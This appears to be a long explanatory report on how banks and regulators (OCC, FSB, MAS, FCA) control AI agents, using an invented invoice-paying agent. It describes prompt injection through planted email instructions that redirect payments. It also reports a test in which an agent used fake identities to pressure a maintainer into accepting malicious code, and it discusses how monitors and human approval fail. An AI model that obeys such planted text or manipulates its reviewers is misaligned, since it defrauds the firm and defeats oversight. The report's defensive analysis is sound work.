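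According to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. An invoice-processing agent could handle 99.9% of invoices correctly and still send the bank's largest payment of the year to a thief. That error would barely change an average that counts every invoice equally.

### Placing the invoice agent in a tier

The framework also includes four illustrative risk tiers. According to Jones Day, Tier 4, the lowest, covers uses that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, while Tier 1 covers uses with significant autonomy and possible effects on customers or finances. Steptoe lists seven factors that examiners may consider when choosing a tier.

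| Factor | The invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Consequences of the decision | A wrong decision sends money to the wrong company or pays twice |
| Reversibility | The bank may be unable to recover the payment |
| Customer or financial impact | The bank can lose money, but its retail customers are not directly affected |
| Autonomy | The agent pays 1,800 invoices a day without approval |
| Data sensitivity | The agent reads suppliers' account details and the bank's email |
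| Explainability | The log shows each step but not reliably why the model chose it |
| Provenance | The model comes from an outside company |

Most of these point towards the upper tiers. However, the 200 invoices a day above 10,000 dollars go to a person for approval, so an examiner might treat them as a separate use with less autonomy. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula nor a fixed set of controls for each tier. Two examiners could therefore apply the framework correctly and still place the same agent in different tiers.

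A tier can also change while the model stays the same. If the bank raised the approval limit from 10,000 to 50,000 dollars, the agent would make more and larger payments without approval. Steptoe says more generally that a change in an agent's authority may materially alter its risk. A bank that reviews its agents only when it replaces the model would miss such a change.

### International, Singaporean and British approaches

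The FSB's sound practices cover more firms and more kinds of AI than the OCC's framework does. They are meant for all types of financial institution, including insurers and asset managers, and they apply to conventional credit scoring as well as to agents. The FSB published a draft in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October.

The FSB's draft lists 12 practices. The first four concern the whole organisation: the board's direction and oversight, a framework for managing AI risk, clear responsibilities, and the skills to keep up with the technology. The next six concern individual uses. A firm should assess how important and risky the use is, choose a suitable system, look after the data, understand how far it can explain the results, test and monitor performance, and arrange human oversight. The last two deal with cyber risk and outside suppliers.

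The practice on explanation is useful for agents because it offers an alternative when no explanation is available. The FSB suggests that a firm either use a more explainable form of AI, where feasible, or consider compensating controls. The invented bank may never learn exactly why its agent chose an account number, but it can compensate by using ordinary software to check the number against the supplier's record before any money leaves.

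The FSB calls the practices a "menu" and doesn't intend them as an international standard. Small firms may apply only the relevant ones. The FSB cannot bind banks, so its influence depends on its member national authorities, which may draw on the practices in their own guidance. The draft has no separate practices for agents, but the FSB recognises in it that some practices matter more when a system is autonomous. The FSB also asked respondents whether it had balanced the risks of AI in general against those of newer forms such as agents.

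On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk that take effect in two stages. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but how well a firm observes them may affect MAS's assessment of the firm's risk. This gives them more force than the OCC's framework, which banks need not apply to themselves.

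In draft guidance put out for consultation in November 2025, MAS asked firms to keep an inventory of their AI and to rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The invoice agent would rate higher for reliance than a tool that summarises invoices for a clerk, even if both used the same model. The draft covered agents along with other AI, and MAS plans to consult specifically on agents in 2027.

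In the United Kingdom, the FCA has relied mainly on existing rules. In January 2026, it asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to review how AI could change retail financial services in the longer term. The Mills Review advises the FCA's board, so its recommendations do not bind firms unless the FCA turns them into rules or guidance. When the review began, the FCA did not plan to add rules for AI because it believed the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers regime already applied. It also offered firms AI Live Testing, a voluntary scheme in which they try out AI in real markets with support from FCA staff.

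In the same month, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised that approach as too passive. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI. It also wanted the FCA to explain how much assurance senior managers need about the AI their firms use.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of British banks, defines models more broadly than the US agencies do. Its principles for model risk management, in effect since May 2024, count methods with qualitative outputs as models and contain no exclusion for generative AI. A British bank subject to these principles would therefore find it harder to argue that its invoice agent doesn't count as a model on the grounds that it doesn't produce a number.

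| Guidance | Scope | Force | Autonomy | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Quantitative models, mainly at large banks | Not enforceable, and non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism | Excludes agents | Validation and monitoring of the models it covers |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | AI at OCC-supervised banks, mainly generative and agentic | A resource for examiners | A main factor in the risk tier | Depends on the importance of the use |
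| FSB sound practices | All AI at all types of financial institution | A voluntary menu | A factor in the choice of human oversight | In proportion to importance and risk |
| MAS guidelines | AI at financial institutions in Singapore | Not law, but observance may affect MAS's view of the firm | General guidance now, with a consultation on agents in 2027 | Evaluation before use and monitoring afterwards, in the 2025 draft |
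| FCA approach at the start of the Mills Review | AI at the firms the FCA regulates | Existing rules bind, but the review's advice does not | No separate rules for agents | Voluntary live testing, and monitoring of customer outcomes under the Consumer Duty |

### Whether agents need a more specific standard

The argument for flexible principles is that detailed rules about a new technology soon go out of date. In May 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that the rapid evolution of AI reinforced the need for adaptable guidance, as the ABA Banking Journal reported. A detailed standard for language models written in early 2023, for example, would probably have focused on whether a chatbot's answers were accurate and covered little about which payment tools a model could call. The OCC's principle about consequences should last longer, because a payment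 to the wrong account does the same damage whichever model sent it.

Flexible guidance can also cost a small bank less to follow. Such a bank may need only a short list of permitted uses for a drafting assistant, and would gain little from the procedures of a large trading bank. The American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group, welcomed the April guidance.

Critics answer that principles leave firms without a standard. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that the April guidance left bankers to sort out many concerns about agents. On this view, the agencies withdrew a framework that banks understood and did not replace it for agents, the technology that most needed one.

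The article supports its concern with a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But few people used generative AI in 2021, so the count probably started from a low base, and it isn't limited to banks. The figure shows that the technology increasingly leads to litigation, but not that a more specific supervisory standard would have prevented the disputes.

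The OCC's framework addresses only part of the criticism. A national bank now knows much more about what an examiner may ask, but not which answers are good enough. Suppose one bank requires approval for payments above 10,000 dollars and another sets the limit at 100,000. Both can say they have matched their controls to the consequences. If neither learns before its next examination whether its limit is acceptable, the more cautious bank does extra approval work that its competitor avoids.

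The lack of numbers is partly deliberate. In its rule on guidance, the OCC says it intends to limit numerical thresholds and other "bright-lines", and to make clear that any it does use are only examples. The agencies also have a legal reason to be cautious. According to the American Banker article, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was a rule, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. An agency that publishes detailed requirements as guidance may face the same objection, which is less likely if it writes "may" and "could". To set a firm standard for agents, the agencies may have to propose a regulation and take public comments, which would take longer.

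How quickly a specific standard would become outdated depends on what it governs. The SEC's market access rule dates from 2010 but still suits trading agents, because it governs the orders, not how the software chooses them. A payment rule could work the same way, such as by requiring a bank to enforce spending limits in software that the agent cannot change. Methods for testing agents are much less settled, so a detailed rule about them would be more likely to become outdated quickly. Specific rules are therefore easier to justify for an agent's permissions than for its tests.

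## Limits on what an agent may do

The invented bank can write in its agent's instructions, "Do not pay more than 10,000 dollars without approval," but an instruction works only if the model follows it. The bank can also set an enforced limit, which is a check in software outside the model that blocks a forbidden action whatever the model returns. For example, it can program the payment tool to refuse any request above 10,000 dollars that has no approval on record.

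An enforced limit does not depend on the model's judgement, because the model can only request a payment. The payment tool receives the request as a few fields, such as the payee, amount and order number. Ordinary code then compares the amount with 10,000 and looks for the approval. The check does not use the model's reasons, so the result is the same whether the model is right, confused or under an attacker's influence. *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out that conventional programs enforce such boundaries through access checks and fixed control flow, while in agents the boundary is often just "prose inside a prompt".

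In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested how well written instructions work by telling three language models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action on a computer, such as deleting a protected file. Each model then judged 150 cases five times. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One permitted all of them because it treated the words "please execute this" as approval, while the other two also demanded confirmation for legitimate deletions. Even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time.

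Jing then put software between the agent and the operating system to check each proposed action against fixed rules. Attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when commands ran directly and 7.7% of the time with every control in place. Without one of those controls, a sandbox in which the operating system itself restricts what a program can access, 30.8% succeeded. These results come from one researcher's preprint on computer commands, so a bank shouldn't expect the same percentages for payments, but the reason for the large difference applies to payments too.

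Enforced limits can also fail if the code contains a mistake, the agent can change the limit, or the agent has another way to access the money. Jing found four defects in the checking software, all through testing rather than design review. The bank should still keep the instruction, since a model that usually follows it will make fewer requests that the software has to refuse.

### Deciding what the agent can reach

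Programmers can use a testable statement of purpose to decide which limits to build, though the statement blocks nothing on its own. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that the statement distinguish actions a system can take alone from those that call for review, approval, abstention or escalation. For the invoice agent, it might read: "Pay invoices against an open purchase order, up to the order's unpaid balance, to the bank account in the supplier's record. Do not create or change orders or supplier records." Each clause can become a software check, but the statement gives no protection in situations its writers did not foresee.

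Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read one mailbox, query the ledger and submit payments. If it has no tool for creating purchase orders, it can't create the missing order for the cash-machine repair, even if creating it seems sensible. *AgentSecBench*, which tested two Qwen3 models, linked the remaining risk to whether the software had removed the forbidden capability before the model produced its output. Least privilege doesn't prevent an agent from misusing the permissions it needs, such as the invoice agent's permission to submit payments.

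Each agent should also have its own identity and credentials instead of using an employee's. The bank can then see which agent made a request and cancel one agent's access without locking out anyone else, though this does not make the agent's requests any more likely to be correct.

A limit on the amount of each payment caps the loss from one payment, but the losses from many payments can still add up to a large sum. The invoice agent pays 1,800 invoices a day without approval. If each came to just under 10,000 dollars, the total would be almost 18 million dollars. The bank therefore also needs a limit on the daily total and on the total for each purchase order. The second would catch the agent that split an invoice to avoid approval. A rate limit caps the number of payments in a period. If the agent normally makes 250 payments an hour, a limit of 300 an hour would stop it from resubmitting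 the same payment thousands of times, but would not stop 250 wrong payments made at the normal pace.

An approved payee list lets an agent pay only bank accounts that an employee has confirmed with the supplier, for instance by calling a phone number already on file. It stops payments to an account that appears only in an email. It doesn't stop the agent from choosing the wrong supplier on the list, and it fails if an employee accepts a forged request to change a supplier's account.

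### Checking a payment before it leaves

Banks have long required one employee to prepare a payment and another to release it. They can split the work between two agents in the same way, but the separation may not be real. According to an industry analysis quoted by Jing, a person cannot approve her own request, but agents can, "by routing through each other". Two copies of the same model may also make the same mistakes, and if both read the same email, an instruction planted in it reaches both. The releasing agent should therefore see only the payment request and the bank's own records, though ordinary software can often do its job better.

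The approval also has to apply to one exact payment. In an early version of Jing's software, an approval covered the description of an action, so the action itself could change afterwards. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. When each approval could be used only once, the software blocked every attempt. For the bank, an approval should become void if the payee or amount changes, and it should expire after one payment. The single-use limit also prevents the double payment that can follow a missing confirmation.

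Independent recalculation means that ordinary software works out what the bank owes without using the agent's answer. For an invoice, the software can take the purchase order amount from the ledger, subtract what the bank has already paid and refuse any payment larger than the remainder. This check catches extra zeros and most duplicates, but it can't catch an error in the order itself or an overpayment that fits within the remaining balance.

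### Stopping, recording and undoing

A circuit breaker automatically halts an agent when a measurement, such as the number of requests the payment tool has refused in the last ten minutes, leaves its normal range. At 250 invoices an hour, a breaker that trips after ten minutes would limit a fault affecting every payment to about 42 payments, compared with 500 if nobody noticed for two hours. The National Law Review lists circuit breakers among the safeguards for systems that run normally while acting wrongly. To catch these failures, the breakers have to measure payments, because the servers will appear to work normally. A fault that adds a few dollars to every invoice may still not push any measurement outside its normal range.

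The bank suspends the agent by canceling its credentials, so the payment tool rejects all further requests. Telling the model to stop is not enough because it might not follow the instruction. Suspension does not recover money already sent, and suppliers still expect payment the next morning. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC points to tested fallback processes alongside kill switches of this kind. Clerks who have not paid an invoice by hand for a year may need to practice doing so.

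The FSB suggests keeping logs so that people can follow an agent's actions as they happen or examine them later. In a tamper-evident log, each entry typically includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so the codes no longer match if someone alters or deletes an entry. This helps investigators but does not prevent payments, and an unaltered log may still be incomplete. When two programs wrote to Jing's log at the same time, it lost 9.66% of the records without warning, and with eight programs it lost 31.32%. A bank can find such gaps by comparing the log with its account statements.

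Reversing a payment is the last resort, and payments are often final, so the bank can hold the agent's payments until the end of the day. During the hold, the bank can easily cancel a mistaken payment. However, the hold delays every supplier's money and does not help if nobody notices the mistake until the following week.

### Knight Capital's missing limits

Knight Capital's trading loss in 2012 shows what automated execution can do when limits exist but nothing enforces them, although no language model was involved. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and a technician missed one. That server still held old code, unused since 2003, which filled a customer's order by sending smaller orders. Knight had since moved the counter that tracked when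 the customer's order was full, and had not retested the old code. On 1 August, new orders activated that code, and it kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled.

Knight checked orders before they reached these servers but had no adequate check on the orders the servers sent out. The SEC gives the example of comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which is a form of independent recalculation. A check therefore has to come after the last component that can make a mistake.

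Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares began to accumulate, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Much like an instruction to a language model, the limit worked only if somebody noticed it and acted on it. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and its figures lagged on that busy morning. By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others.

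Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

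If Knight Capital had connected a firm-wide limit to its order system, as the SEC's market access rule already required, the fault would still have occurred, but the software would have stopped trading at the limit. The halt would have been automatic, so nobody would have had to read emails quickly or diagnose the fault correctly first.

### Two bad invoices and one that passes

The invented bank can apply the same controls to its 12,400-dollar invoice. In one version, a planted instruction says the supplier has changed banks, and the agent requests a payment of the right amount to a new account. In the other, the agent misreads 12,400 as 124,000 and requests a payment to the correct account. Both requests would go to a human approver because they exceed 10,000 dollars, but software can check them first. If the payment tool also refuses any payment above 100,000 dollars, it would block the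 second request.

| Control | Planted instruction: right amount, new account | Wrong amount: 124,000 dollars, right account |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | Supplies the rule about accounts | Supplies the rule about unpaid balances |
| Least privilege | Stops the agent from adding the new account to the supplier's record | No effect |
| Separate identity | Identifies the agent that made the request | Identifies the agent that made the request |
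| Amount limit | Misses it | Blocks it |
| Rate limit | Misses it | Misses it |
| Approved payee list | Blocks it | Misses it |
| Separate releasing agent | May catch it by checking the supplier's record | May catch it by checking the order |
| Independent recalculation | Misses it | Blocks it |
| Circuit breaker | Misses one payment, but may stop a series | Misses one payment, but may stop a series |
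| Suspension | Prevents repeats once staff notice | Prevents repeats once staff notice |
| Tamper-evident log | Helps staff trace the email | Helps staff trace the misreading |
| Reversal | Works if staff notice during the hold | Works if staff notice during the hold |

Only the payee list is certain to block the planted instruction, so the bank's protection depends heavily on who can edit that list. The amount limit and recalculation both block the wrong amount, but recalculation can also catch errors that fall below the limit. If the agent had misread an invoice for 1,240 dollars as 12,400, the amount limit would have allowed the payment, while recalculation would still have found that it exceeded the order.

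Suppose two approved suppliers with similar names both service the bank's cash machines. One sends an invoice for 840 dollars. The agent matches it to the other company's open order, which has 5,000 dollars left on it, and pays that company. The payment goes to the wrong company but stays within every limit, because the payee is on the approved list, the amount is small and within the order's balance, and the agent has used only permitted tools. The log accurately records a completed payment.

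The bank will probably learn of the error when the unpaid supplier complains, and it can ask the company that was paid instead for a refund or a credit. The limits kept this loss small, but one such error every working day would misdirect $210,000 a year. Tighter amount limits would not help much, because the amount is not unusual. The bank could require the payment tool to match the tax number on the invoice to the supplier's record. That would catch this error, but there would be others the bank had not thought of, so the agent's accuracy still matters within its limits.

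### Keeping strangers' text away from the agent's authority

These controls act on a request after the model has read the attacker's text. Some researchers try to keep that text away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. This is unproven, but it is a reason to have the software around the model separate them instead.

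CaMeL, a 2025 design that Jing describes, uses two language models. A privileged model receives only trusted instructions, while a quarantined model handles untrusted data. In the invented bank, the privileged model would plan to get the supplier, amount and order number, look up the order, then request payment. The quarantined model would read the email and return only those three values. If the email contained a hidden instruction to forward the mailbox, the quarantined model would have no tool for doing so and the plan would not change, though the model could still return a false amount.

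In CaMeL, the software that carries out the plan therefore also enforces rules about what the system may do with each piece of data. A related technique, information flow control, labels data by its source and tracks where it goes. The bank could label every account number from an email as untrusted and forbid the software from paying into that account. The account number for a payment would have to come from the supplier's record.

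Strict separation makes some legitimate work impossible. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) criticises an earlier design, f-secure LLM, for preventing untrusted data from influencing the agent's plan even when the user wants it to. If a supplier emails, "This invoice replaces the one we sent on Monday," the agent ought to cancel Monday's payment, but under f-secure LLM the email could not change the agent's plan. Prompt Flow Integrity also isolates untrusted data, but allows controlled use of it where the user intends. This makes the agent more useful but gives attackers somewhat more opportunity to influence it.

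Researchers have measured how such protection affects task completion on AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents carry out everyday tasks and may meet planted instructions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits on tool calls, enforced outside the model, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The limits lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points when the experiment simulated a person's approval for actions that needed it. A real approver takes time and is sometimes away, so the limits would probably hinder a bank's work more than this by delaying it. Jing also cites results for Task Shield, which checks whether each instruction and tool call serves the user's goal. With it, agents completed 69.79% of tasks and 2.07% of attacks succeeded. A bank can't work out how much Task Shield reduced task completion without knowing the same agents' completion rate when unprotected.

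### Whether limits remove the benefit

There is some evidence that strict limits make an agent less useful. After a review of individual cases, Jing found that the full set of controls wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. In a separate sample, Claude Opus 5, guided only by an instruction, failed to carry out 1 of 30 legitimate tasks. But it also permitted 53 of 59 attempts to get around the rules, so it was easier to use largely because it refused so little.

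If limits at the invented bank wrongly blocked 11.1% of its 2,000 daily invoices, clerks would still have to handle about 222 a day by hand, though that is far less work than handling them all. The 11.1% figure is uncertain because Jing's benchmark contained only 54 normal operations, and a different result on one of them would change the rate by almost two percentage points.

The limits are likely to block unusual invoices, such as those with a missing order or a new bank account. This strengthens the objection, because handling unusual cases is the main advantage of an agent over fixed-rule automation. But the limits restrict only what the agent can do with money. It can still read the invoice, find the service contract, work out what has gone wrong and prepare the payment for a clerk, who might then need two minutes instead of twenty.

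Waiting for a person's approval is harder to justify when the benefit comes from acting quickly. An agent that blocks stolen cards is of little use if it has to wait for a clerk, and a trading agent may miss the price it was meant to get. The firm can let such agents act at once but limit how much they do in total. A broker can't have someone study every order, but software can check each order's size in a fraction of a second and stop all trading when the firm's position reaches a set amount.

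## Human approval and monitoring

Software limits can't catch a payment that breaks no rule, such as the 840 dollars sent to the wrong cash-machine company, so banks also rely on people. At the invented bank, a clerk approves each of the 200 daily payments above 10,000 dollars before the agent can submit it. Another clerk watches the remaining 1,800.

In Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's definitions, human-in-the-loop generally means that a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, while human-on-the-loop generally means that a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice between them may depend on the potential consequences, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and whether the bank can reverse the action.

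In its June draft, the FSB uses the second term more loosely, for people who intervene periodically or only when necessary. A clerk who does other work until an alert arrives would fit that description but may not be "actively monitoring" in the OCC's sense. A bank should therefore record what the person does during the working day, since the label alone doesn't show how closely they monitor the agent.

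Both definitions require more than a named reviewer. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC says that reviewers may need enough expertise and information to judge an action, along with the capacity and power to refuse, change or stop it. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in automated decisions was insufficient. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that the reviewer needs practical power to act in the time available. The FSB also suggests that firms reward the quality of reviewers' decisions. A clerk assessed only on how many invoices she clears has an incentive to check them less carefully.

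### Two reviewers who cannot prevent a bad payment

Suppose the planted instruction has led the agent to try to pay the 12,400 dollars into a new account. The approver sees an approve button below a summary written by the agent: "Cash-machine repair, 12,400 dollars, matches purchase order". The summary is accurate but omits the account number. The approver satisfies the OCC's definition of human-in-the-loop because she reviews the payment before it goes out, but she cannot catch the fraud from this screen, however experienced she is.

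The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a similar workflow, in which a member of staff sees a summary and can approve, edit or refer the case. The software frames the decision before the reviewer begins, because it selects the relevant facts and presents one action as the default.

An agent's account may also be deliberately misleading. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. The agent created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. A human reviewer caught the attempt. The testers had switched off some safety filters, so a bank's agent is less likely to behave this way, but the Institute noted that in several cases only human vigilance had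 stopped the agents from succeeding.

Neely concludes that approvers need context that doesn't come from the agent. At the invented bank, ordinary software could fetch the original invoice, the purchase order and the supplier's record, and highlight any difference between them and the requested payment. The approver would then see the new account number even if the agent hadn't mentioned it.

If the agent sends instant payments and the clerk who watches the smaller ones sees a list of completed payments, she may notice a wrong account within a minute and still be unable to get the money back. She can suspend the agent to prevent the next wrong payment. But the OCC's definition requires a practical ability to intervene, and she has none for the payment already sent. Holding payments until the end of the day would give her that ability.

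She also has very little time for each payment, because the agent makes 225 unapproved payments an hour, or one every 16 seconds. Greenberg Traurig reports the OCC's warning that monitoring may undermine oversight if it leaves too little time to intervene. In its draft, the FSB similarly warned that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to act quickly, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

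### How many people it takes

A proper check means opening the invoice, comparing it with the order and confirming the account, which might take five minutes. At that pace, checking all 2,000 invoices would take about 167 hours a day. The bank would need 21 people working eight hours each without a break, so it would have automated very little.

| What people check | Invoices a day | Hours a day | People, at eight hours each | Invoices nobody reads |
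|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every invoice | 2,000 | 167 | 21 | 0 |
| Invoices above 10,000 dollars | 200 | 17 | About 2 | 1,800 |
| Invoices above 10,000 dollars and a random 5% of the rest | 290 | 24 | About 3 | 1,710 |

Checking only the 200 largest of 2,000 invoices cuts the work by nine tenths and focuses it on the invoices where a mistake would cost the most. But if the agent is equally likely to get any invoice wrong, nine in ten of its mistakes will, on average, be among the 1,800 that nobody checks.

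Checking a random sample of the smaller invoices partly fills this gap. A 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including an isolated mistake, but it is much more likely to catch a repeated one. If the agent misreads a new layout on 100 invoices, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. The clerk still has to recognise the mistake, and if she reads the sample after the payments have gone out, she can only limit further losses.

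Real firms face similar costs. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by a technology vendor's executive, reports that McKinsey found human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Model usage charges made up 20% to 25%. The proportions will differ for invoices, but with costs like these, firms are tempted to give reviewers less than five minutes.

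### How well people check automated advice

The arithmetic holds only if a reviewer who looks at a wrong invoice notices the mistake. Experiments in other fields suggest that reviewers often won't because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on advice from a machine that is usually right.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and prompted them to act. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Some students also followed the aid's advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

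Experts do better, but they are still much less accurate when an AI system's suggestion is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group classified 82% and 46% correctly.

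Almost a quarter of the suggestions in that experiment were wrong, but an approver at the invented bank would see far fewer mistakes. With 200 invoices a day and one error per thousand, a faulty invoice would reach the approvers about once a week. People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The bank shouldn't assume the same 30% miss rate, because comparing an invoice with an order is more methodical than scanning a picture, but its approvers would be looking for something ten times rarer.

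*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using language-model agents for simulated everyday tasks, including credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users could take part in each stage. Taking part in execution could help when the plan was good, but users easily placed too much trust in a bad plan that looked plausible.

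A larger trial tested Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an account of the trial by the software vendor Unless, reports that Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers. Users approved 97% of permission requests, which alone proves little because most commands are harmless. More worryingly, human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%.

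*Unless* argues that Anthropic had no commercial reason to make human approval look bad. But Anthropic published the figures while announcing that Claude Code would ask for approval less often by default, so it had some reason to favour the automated check. Programmers who want to get on with their work may also be less careful than clerks whose job is to approve payments. The trial is good evidence that frequent approval requests can fail badly, but much weaker evidence of how often a bank's approvers would fail.

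A bank can measure how its reviewers perform. The FSB suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations, a habit known as rubber-stamping. But the approval rate is a poor guide to how carefully someone reviews. If the agent gets 999 invoices in 1,000 right, a careful reviewer will approve 99.9% of them and a reviewer who reads nothing will approve 100%.

Planting faulty invoices in the queue would distinguish the two. Airport security services similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into the X-rays their staff examine. Ten planted invoices a day would add 50 minutes of work, and the payment tool would discard any that the approver let through. The planted invoices would also raise the share of faulty invoices from 0.1% to about 5%, giving approvers a reason to keep looking.

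### When the agent has to ask

People can check only some of an agent's actions well, so the bank has to decide which ones. In its June draft, the FSB suggested that firms require human approval, or authorisation by two people, for transactions above a certain value. The final October text goes further. According to CNA, it says that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and that more intensive human oversight "will be critical" in higher-risk uses. The FSB attributed the stronger wording to feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks that agents bring.

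According to Infocom, a Greek technology publication, the final text still ties the intensity of oversight to the importance and risk of the use, and to the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The draft listed the same five factors.

Approval triggers based on risk can catch forged invoices that a value threshold alone would miss. An attacker who knows about the 10,000-dollar threshold will send a forged invoice for 9,000. The invented bank could therefore also require approval when the account number is new, when the supplier has never sent an invoice before or when the amount is far above that supplier's usual bill. If these triggers flagged 3% of the smaller invoices, approvers would have 54 more to check each day, which would take four and a half hours. The Business Times article similarly says that a large transfer to a new counterparty may warrant human judgement, while assembling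 documents within tight permissions may not.

The payment tool should apply these triggers, as it does the other limits, because an agent that has accepted a false account number will not detect that it needs approval. The tool can apply only triggers that ordinary code can check. If the bank wants approval whenever an invoice is "unclear", a model has to decide which invoices are unclear, and it may be wrong even when its confidence is high. Mayer Brown advises banks to specify the precise threshold at which an agent must stop and ask.

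The FSB also dropped a comparison between agents and staff. In June, it had suggested adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". According to CNA, the FSB instead asks firms in the October text to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The comparison had some value because an agent, like a worker under personnel procedures, needs a manager, a job description and access rights that end when the job does. But those procedures also encourage a kind of trust that agents haven't earned. A bank may raise a clerk's approval limit after a year of good work because it expects the clerk to keep working the same way. An agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, according to the final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*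 (2026). A clean record before such a change is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave afterwards.

A clerk also understands what her employer wants. If her manager tells her to clear every invoice on the day it arrives, she will probably realise that she still can't split a payment to avoid needing approval. The bank has to give the agent that rule explicitly and enforce it.

### Having another model watch

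Many firms doubt that human review can keep up with agents. At Bank of England roundtables, regulated firms described the human-in-the-loop concept as "challenged by the rise of agentic AI" and wanted to move towards testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). These firms have an interest in that conclusion because they would have to pay the reviewers, but 21 people for one invoice agent suggests that their doubts are reasonable.

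The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB recognised in a June draft that watching agents in real time becomes less practical as their use spreads. The FSB added that another AI agent may need to help monitor an agent's intermediate steps. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, found some of its member authorities experimenting with AI that assesses other AI, which it calls "AI as a judge".

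People can still make decisions when there are few enough to consider each one properly. One bank monitors more than 80 million signals a day, according to The Asian Banker, and its fraud analysts approve every new detection rule. The analysts can keep up because they review the rules, which software then applies to the signals.

A monitor can be ordinary software or a second language model. Ordinary software is better at exact comparisons, such as whether a payment exceeds the order. A language model can also read the invoice and the agent's steps and check whether they are consistent. For the 840-dollar invoice, it might flag that the name differs slightly from the one on the order, even though nobody wrote a rule about names.

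The best evidence for automated monitoring here is the 89% catch rate in Anthropic's trial, because the automated check and the human reviewers faced the same kind of decision. The false positive rate, the share of legitimate payments wrongly flagged, also matters, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch 100%. If the invented bank's monitor wrongly flagged 2% of the smaller invoices, clerks would have 36 more to check each day, which would take three hours.

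The main objection is that a monitor built on a similar model may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. Buying the monitor from another company therefore helps, but perhaps less than a bank would expect, because the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different providers.

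In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Both studies used test questions and similar tasks rather than payments, so they show that models' errors overlap, but not how much they would overlap on invoices.

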